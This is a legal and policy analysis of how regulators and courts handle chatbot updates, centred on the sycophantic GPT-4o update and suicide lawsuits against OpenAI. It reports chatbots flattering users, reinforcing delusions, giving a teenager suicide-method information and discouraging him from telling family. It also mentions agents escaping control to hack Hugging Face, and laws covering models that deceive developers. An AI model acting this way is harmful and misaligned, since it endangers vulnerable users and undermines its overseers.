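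The British assessments deal with illegal content and content harmful to children, such as encouragement of self-harm. Before releasing an update, a provider should find out whether it makes the chatbot more likely to help a teenager hide an eating disorder. The Act does not cover a chatbot's praise for an adult's bad business plan, even if an update caused it.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for "human-like" AI services that simulate a personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft required a provider to carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial regulator when it launched such a service, when new technology caused major changes to the service, or when the service reached a million registered users. It also prohibited providers from manipulating users emotionally or aiming to replace their social contact. The draft did not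 define a major change, but because the rules concern services that simulate a personality, a regulator could more easily argue that a new personality counts as one.

### What the company has to publish or report

When a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model in California, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

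New York rewrote its law to match California's, so the two are almost the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger as California's law. Its rules on frameworks are slightly stricter, requiring them to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs.

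If something goes wrong after release, the deadlines depend on the place and the harm.

| Incident | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code: a death | 10 days |
| EU code: serious harm to someone's mental or physical health | 15 days |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days |
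| New York: critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California and New York: critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

Suppose a company discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that it lost control of a model and someone was injured. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell New York and until 19 January to tell California, unless someone is still in danger.

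The two states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by loss of control or by theft of a model's weights, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A suicide after months of conversation with a flattering chatbot would not normally qualify. It could qualify as a serious incident in the EU, where the term includes incidents that indirectly lead to a death and the code explicitly mentions mental health. The company would still have to learn of the death and its model's part in it.

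The public will see little of this reporting, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

### Updates that users must hear about

The EU's Digital Content Directive, which has applied since 2022, may be the law that best fits everyday updates, although it was not written for chatbots. It covers digital services that consumers pay for, and most of those they receive in exchange for personal data. If a company changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The company must also tell users clearly about the change and not charge them for it.

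If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must notify users reasonably in advance and tell them they can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The company can avoid cancellations by letting users keep the old version.

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. A consumer in Lyon with a paid subscription could argue that slightly worse results on hard tasks were more than a minor loss. Anthropic could answer that she got faster replies in return and could switch back to high effort. It announced the change in the program, but only on the day, which is not much notice. A company cannot give notice of a fault it doesn't know about, so for the caching bug she would have to argue that the service no longer matched what Anthropic had promised.

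California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires simpler notices. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Chatbots used only for customer service or office work are exempt. OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT is only an office tool, because it has a memory and many people confide in it. A company that runs a companion chatbot must disclose that it isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. The company must also remind users it knows to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break.

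SB 243 doesn't require a new assessment when a chatbot changes, but it bars a company from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide and to direct people at risk to crisis services. The company must publish details of the protocol. A careful operator would retest the protocol after every update, because an injured user can sue if it fails, and showing that it worked in the previous version is unlikely to help.

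### When a company breaks its own rules

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it complies. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither ban applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

The first public dispute over these rules concerned an update to a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment that the model lacked. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to Nolan, the company considered the framework's wording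 ambiguous and had used the model's safety report to clarify it.

OpenAI's reading may have been honest, but its answer shows a weakness in the law. A company writes the rule, decides what it means when a release is due, and can then rely on its own good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Requiring companies to publish clarifications of their rules before they decide on a release would reduce the temptation to choose whichever interpretation allows the release of a finished model.

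Employees may be best placed to notice a breach. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send them monthly updates on any investigation and share the reports with directors every quarter. OpenAI's Model Behavior testers, who objected to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, would probably not have been covered, because their job was to judge tone and they were not alleging a catastrophic risk.

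### Older consumer laws and the attorneys general

State and federal officials can act against chatbot companies under laws that weren't written for AI. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. Among other things, it asked how they develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and test for harm before and after release. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, though the answers could lead to an investigation. The orders also didn't require companies to file anything new each time they changed a chatbot.

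That December, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories asked for much more. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists 13 recipients, counting the companion app Replika separately from its maker, Luka. The letter was about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which made it closer to the GPT-4o failure than any of the statutes. It cited several deaths, including those of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 76-year-old in New Jersey. The attorneys general wanted companies to:

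- test models for these outputs before release
- prepare procedures for recalling a model that produces them
- name executives responsible for the results
- commission independent audits and let the auditors publish without the company's approval
- warn users clearly, and notify those whom a chatbot had exposed to harmful answers

The letter was not an order or a subpoena, so ignoring its deadline of 16 January 2026 carried no penalty in itself. But companies had reason to take it seriously because the signatories enforce consumer protection laws. The letter also put all 13 companies on notice about flattery, so none could later claim it had not been warned. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) quotes William Tong as expecting his colleagues to stay active on the subject in the coming year.

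The attorneys general asked for meetings as well as commitments, so some companies may have answered privately. The companies' later conduct is mixed. Five of the recipients, counting xAI through its owner SpaceX, have agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors, but mostly to check for other dangers. OpenAI has added mental health tests but reports less about sycophancy.

California has since used the older laws to sue OpenAI. The suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the cyberattack on Hugging Face by agents the company was testing. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI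 told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation.

The penalty in that case is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Penalties for a misleading statement about a chatbot with millions of users could add up in the same way.

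### The GPT-4o update under today's rules

Suppose OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o today, after the same retraining and the same tests.

| Rule | Would the update set it off? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly, because the model was retrained, but OpenAI could argue that its reasons for accepting severe risks still held |
| Digital Services Act | Doubtful, even if ChatGPT were designated, because a change of tone is not clearly a new function |
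| Digital Content Directive | Possibly, if users could show that flattery made ChatGPT worse in more than a minor way |
| Online Safety Act | Probably, where the Act covers ChatGPT, but only for illegal content and harm to children |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not |
| California's training-data law | Probably, but only for a summary of the data |
| SB 243 | No new assessment, though an injured user might be able to sue |
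| General consumer law | No duty to test, but possible action afterwards |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act might not apply to GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model, but outside estimates fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 threshold in the two American laws. OpenAI's current models are more likely to exceed both.

Even for a larger model, the American laws would not cover what was wrong with the update. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without real human supervision, or a model that evades control. The mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries documented happened in separate conversations,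 so they would not have counted as a single incident, however many there were. On the day of release, OpenAI could have published an accurate transparency report that did not mention flattery.

The EU code comes closer, because it tells companies to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. It names four risks, including harmful manipulation, and tells companies to look for others, including risks to public health. A chatbot that encourages delusions in a small fraction of several hundred million users could reasonably count as a public health risk. OpenAI reads harmful manipulation more narrowly, so the AI Office would probably have to press the company to assess this risk.

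The AI Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques if these distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach 7% of turnover. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect. OpenAI's update is a poor test case because the company did not set out to manipulate anyone. A company that kept a reward for flattery after seeing evidence of harm would have a weaker defence.

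In the United States, consumer law is the more promising route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive claims. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Users who don't know that a chatbot has just become more flattering can hardly avoid the effect. OpenAI could reply that the injuries were rare, that most users benefited, and that it began withdrawing the update within four days. That is a decent defence for April 2025, but it would be weaker for a company that repeated the mistake after the letter from the attorneys general.

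Children have somewhat more protection. Under the Online Safety Act, covered services that children are likely to use must assess changes for harm to children, and SB 243 has extra rules for users the company knows are minors. But none of these laws would have required OpenAI to test the update for flattery.

### Whether federal law will override the states

No federal statute overrides these state laws yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces attempts to override them up to the end of November. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules would override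 a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

The group is right that an executive order can't repeal a statute, but pressure can still lead a state to change its law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had decided xAI and the Justice Department's lawsuits against it. The new version removed many of the old one's testing requirements.

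Congress could settle the matter. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan proposed that federal law replace only weaker state laws. Her version is more likely to advance in the House after Democrats take control there in January.

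For chatbot updates, the bill's exceptions matter more than its ban. It would preserve general consumer law, rules for companies that deploy AI and protections for children, so SB 243 and the Unfair Competition Law would probably survive. The laws most at risk are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which would have done little about the GPT-4o update. However, OpenAI both develops and runs ChatGPT, so a court that read "developer" broadly could still put some of the preserved protections in doubt.

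### Vague thresholds and their cost

Companies complain that they can't obey a rule without knowing what triggers it, and some officials agree. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version is closer to California's law, so companies don't have to follow two different systems, but it still doesn't define "substantial modification".

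The cost of checking whether a change triggers a legal duty is easier to estimate than the cost of guessing wrong. If a company makes 150 changes a year and a lawyer spends three hours on each in each of four jurisdictions, the checks take 1,800 hours, or about one full-time job. That is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Delay is a better objection to checking than cost. If lawyers disagree about whether a change is significant, the company may hold back an urgent fix while they argue, or release it and risk a fine.

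In the text of SB 53, California's legislators answered the complaint about burden by noting that the leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law mostly makes existing practice compulsory, accepts system cards that companies would have written anyway and exempts smaller developers from its strictest duties. Regulators also have a reason to avoid precise numerical thresholds. If a law required a report whenever a test score changed by 5%, companies would have an incentive to split a large change into several updates of 4%.

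A regulator can reduce uncertainty about which changes trigger a duty by publishing examples, as Ofcom partly does with its list of factors, without setting a single numerical threshold. California is poorly placed to do this because its Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but "substantially modified" is not among them. New York's Department of Financial Services has general power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could specify that retraining the default model with a new reward signal counts as a substantial modification and that correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt does not.

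## Lawsuits over how a chatbot was tested

No law required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for flattery, but an injured user can still ask a jury whether a careful company would have done so. Before trial, her lawyers can use a process called discovery to demand internal test results, testers' messages and records of who approved the release. Shareholders can usually inspect only board papers, which reveal much less. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), even a company that wins on a point of law may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments.

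In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger. They also sued up to ten unnamed employees who allegedly took part in decisions to cut testing short, so staff who approve a release could become defendants.

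OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

### What the Raines have to prove

The complaint makes seven claims. Two of them, wrongful death and a "survival" claim for what Adam could have sued over had he lived, depend on the other five. The table puts those five in four groups.

| Claim | What the family must prove | How testing matters |
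|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design caused harm and OpenAI can't show that the benefits outweighed the risks | The family need not prove careless testing, but results can reveal risks and safer designs |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | OpenAI didn't adequately warn of a danger that was known or knowable | A danger that available tests would have found may count as knowable |
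| Negligence, in design and in warnings | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have | What OpenAI tested, and for how long, is central |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively, and Adam lost money | Results can show whether OpenAI's safety claims were misleading |

If OpenAI had run every test then available and found nothing, it would have a good defence to negligence. It could still lose on design defect, because strict liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. The lost money in the unfair competition claim is what Adam paid for his ChatGPT Plus subscription. The family also wants a court order that includes quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

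The standard for punitive damages is higher. In California, the family needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding people's safety. A director, officer or senior manager must also have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Evidence that an executive knowingly overruled testers' objections could therefore help the family more than a bad test score.

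The family also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations. ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted text, and the family argues this proves a safer design was feasible. The comparison supports refusing requests about suicide methods, but it is a weaker argument for ending the whole conversation, since that could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to.

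### The claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week

The Raines allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Both allegations concern the model's original launch, not the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew eleven months later.

The complaint attributes the one-week figure only to "reports". Its details match a July 2024 Washington Post article, in which an anonymous employee said staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI told the newspaper that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. The complaint gives no source for a more serious allegation, that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could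 cause harm.

The complaint quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the process "squeezed", which gives some support to the claim that testing was rushed. But that team evaluates catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so even with another month it might not have tested how the chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers.

Adam started using ChatGPT four months after GPT-4o launched, and OpenAI updated the model several times before he died. The Raines may therefore have a stronger argument about the months after the launch than about the week before it. A deadline might explain why testing was rushed that week, but it wouldn't explain a failure to run longer tests in the following eleven months.

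The Raines infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. They rely on the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI published nineteen days before they sued. According to the card, GPT-4o got a perfect score on instructions for self-harm when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5% in a better test that used conversations with several turns. The card doesn't prove the Raines right, because it doesn't list the tests OpenAI ran in 2024, and its scores may come from a later version of the model than the one Adam used.

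### How later complaints reuse OpenAI's words

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In summer 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, also sued that summer, alleging that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged him to attempt suicide in March 2025.

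Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, the complaint in his case, draws heavily on what OpenAI and its staff had already said:

- It quotes OpenAI's first statement about the April 2025 update, which admitted that GPT-4o's answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous".
- It cites release notes from November 2024 and January 2025 that advertised more natural and tailored writing, and alleges that OpenAI designed these updates to create emotional bonds.
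- It quotes Altman's reply to criticism from safety researchers, "we have a lot more to do", and alleges that OpenAI did not follow through.
- It repeats the employee's remark about the launch party and the allegation of one week's testing.

The Raines quote the same admission about supportive but disingenuous answers. But OpenAI was describing an update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam died and several weeks after Lines's suicide attempt, so neither was using that version when he was harmed. Their lawyers can argue that earlier versions had the same fault. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which gives that argument some support.

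The plaintiffs in seven of the first eight California cases told the court that all eight involved the same product "(and even version)". However, the name GPT-4o covered a series of versions. To connect a test result with an injury, a court has to know which version the user was talking to at the time. A dated record of every change would help establish that.

Repetition can also make an allegation look better supported than it is. The Raines allege that Altman directed the "design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT. A suit the Florida Attorney General filed in June 2026 uses almost the same words, but this adds no evidence. To prove at trial what happened before the launch party, lawyers will need a witness or internal documents, because an anonymous remark in a newspaper is hearsay. Courts generally admit a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, so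 lawyers suing OpenAI can generally use its public statements.

### Where the cases stand

On 3 February 2026, a judge coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused them until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

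That family's son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026 at 15. His father believes ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before Mathias died, so this case probably concerns a newer model and the mental health tests OpenAI had added by then.

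Strict liability applies to products, but OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In December, Focal News still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that California courts have disagreed about whether online platforms are products.

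The best-known ruling is from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case in federal court in Florida. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a flattering answer is harder to classify because it is expression that results from how the company trained the model. Plaintiffs may therefore do better to challenge the reward signal used in training, or the company's failure to run a test, than any particular sentence the chatbot produced.

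The *Garcia* judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, but that ruling doesn't bind the California courts. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected attempts to protect chatbots with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. That law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers.

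To prove causation, the plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only one. If they claim that testing was careless, they also have to show that a reasonable test would have found the fault, that OpenAI would then have changed or delayed the model, and that doing so would have prevented the injury. A good record of what staff knew can help prove the first two points but not the third.

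In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

**Executives.** California holds an officer liable for a company's wrongs only if he took part in them or directed them, which is why the complaints emphasise Altman's alleged decisions about the launch date and testing. In *Garcia*, the judge kept Character.AI's two founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the product, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs in many of these cases. That ruling concerned the Florida court's power over the founders, not their liability. It matters little in California, where Altman lives, but it could matter in Florida and in Texas, where the attorney general also sued him, according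 to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several similar cases on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury will decide whether Character.AI's design or testing caused the death in *Garcia*.

A separate federal case against OpenAI concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that overlapping state suits were not a reason to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

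Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Oregon followed in November, according to *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that it moved from one release to the next without enough testing. A state enforcing a consumer law generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these suits could bring OpenAI's test records into court more easily.

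### What the law protects after a failure

California's Evidence Code bars evidence of a later fix as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct, because companies might hesitate to make repairs if juries could treat them as admissions of fault. Lawyers can still use the fix for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness who says a safer design was impossible.

California gives companies less protection from evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a vehicle accident blamed an aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer later began making from malleable iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. It reasoned that a company selling thousands of vehicles would not risk many more accidents and lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to avoid creating evidence against itself.

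Federal courts follow a different rule, which also bars using later fixes to prove a defect or the need for a warning. The table shows how the rules would usually apply to a chatbot, though a judge can still exclude evidence that is irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial.

| Evidence | Negligence, California court | Strict liability, California court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sycophancy test added after the injury | Barred as proof of fault | Allowed | Barred as proof of fault or defect |
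| A postmortem's account of what staff knew before release | Usually allowed | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| Testers' messages from before the release | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A fix made before this user's injury | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

If OpenAI persuades the California court that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims fail, and the plaintiffs also lose their easiest way to tell a jury about later safety tests.

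The last row matters most for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. OpenAI's May 2025 postmortem came after Adam Raine's death but almost a year before Mathias Habib's. The rule on later fixes would therefore not stop lawyers in the Habib case from using the postmortem to show that OpenAI already knew a chatbot could become dangerously agreeable.

### The cost of a candid postmortem

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it chose to disclose that its testers had been uneasy about the update and that it had no release test for sycophancy. The disclosure could help other developers check their own tests and help users judge whether to trust the next update. A lawyer for someone injured by the April update could also cite both facts at the start of a complaint against OpenAI.

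The *Ault* court's reasoning is persuasive for fixes but less so for explanations. A company has to repair a chatbot that is driving users away, even if a jury may later hear about the repair. But it doesn't have to explain why its staff missed the fault, and its lawyers may advise it not to.

However, a company gets only limited protection from not publishing a postmortem, because plaintiffs can usually get the underlying facts in discovery. A published postmortem mainly helps them earlier, when they must write a specific complaint without internal documents. A company that expects to be sued anyway therefore gives up relatively little by publishing one.

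Legislators could reduce the remaining legal risk of publishing a postmortem. In aviation, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from presenting a prompt, public postmortem as an admission of fault, while leaving the original test results and messages available as evidence. The main drawback is that companies might write flattering accounts, knowing that nobody could quote them to a jury. To discourage this, legislators could remove the protection from any account that proved misleading.

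### The cost of keeping no records

A company gains little under strict liability by having testers raise their doubts in person and write nothing down, because a design can be defective even if nobody at the company knew about the danger. A failure-to-warn claim can also cover a danger the company didn't know about, if it was knowable. If the jury weighs a design's benefits against its risks, OpenAI has to show that the benefits were greater, which is difficult without test results.

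Suppose testers at three companies think their company's update is too flattering, and each company releases its update anyway. At the first, managers record the objection, spend two days running 300 test conversations, find no increase in flattery and write down why they are going ahead. At the second, managers record the objection and ignore it. At the third, the testers complain informally and nobody records it.

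If a user is harmed, the first company has good evidence that it took care, even though its test missed the problem. The second is in the worst position, because its own records could support punitive damages. The third may avoid punitive damages, but its testers can still testify about what they said, and it has no record that anyone listened. A written warning is therefore a serious legal risk mainly when no one responds to it.

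Deleting records later is even riskier. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant evidence, and a California jury may infer that anything the company deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. Some companies may instead ask lawyers to run their safety reviews, because communications made to get legal advice are often confidential. That can keep the lawyers' analysis from plaintiffs, but not the test results themselves. It may also keep the analysis from the engineers who have to fix the model.
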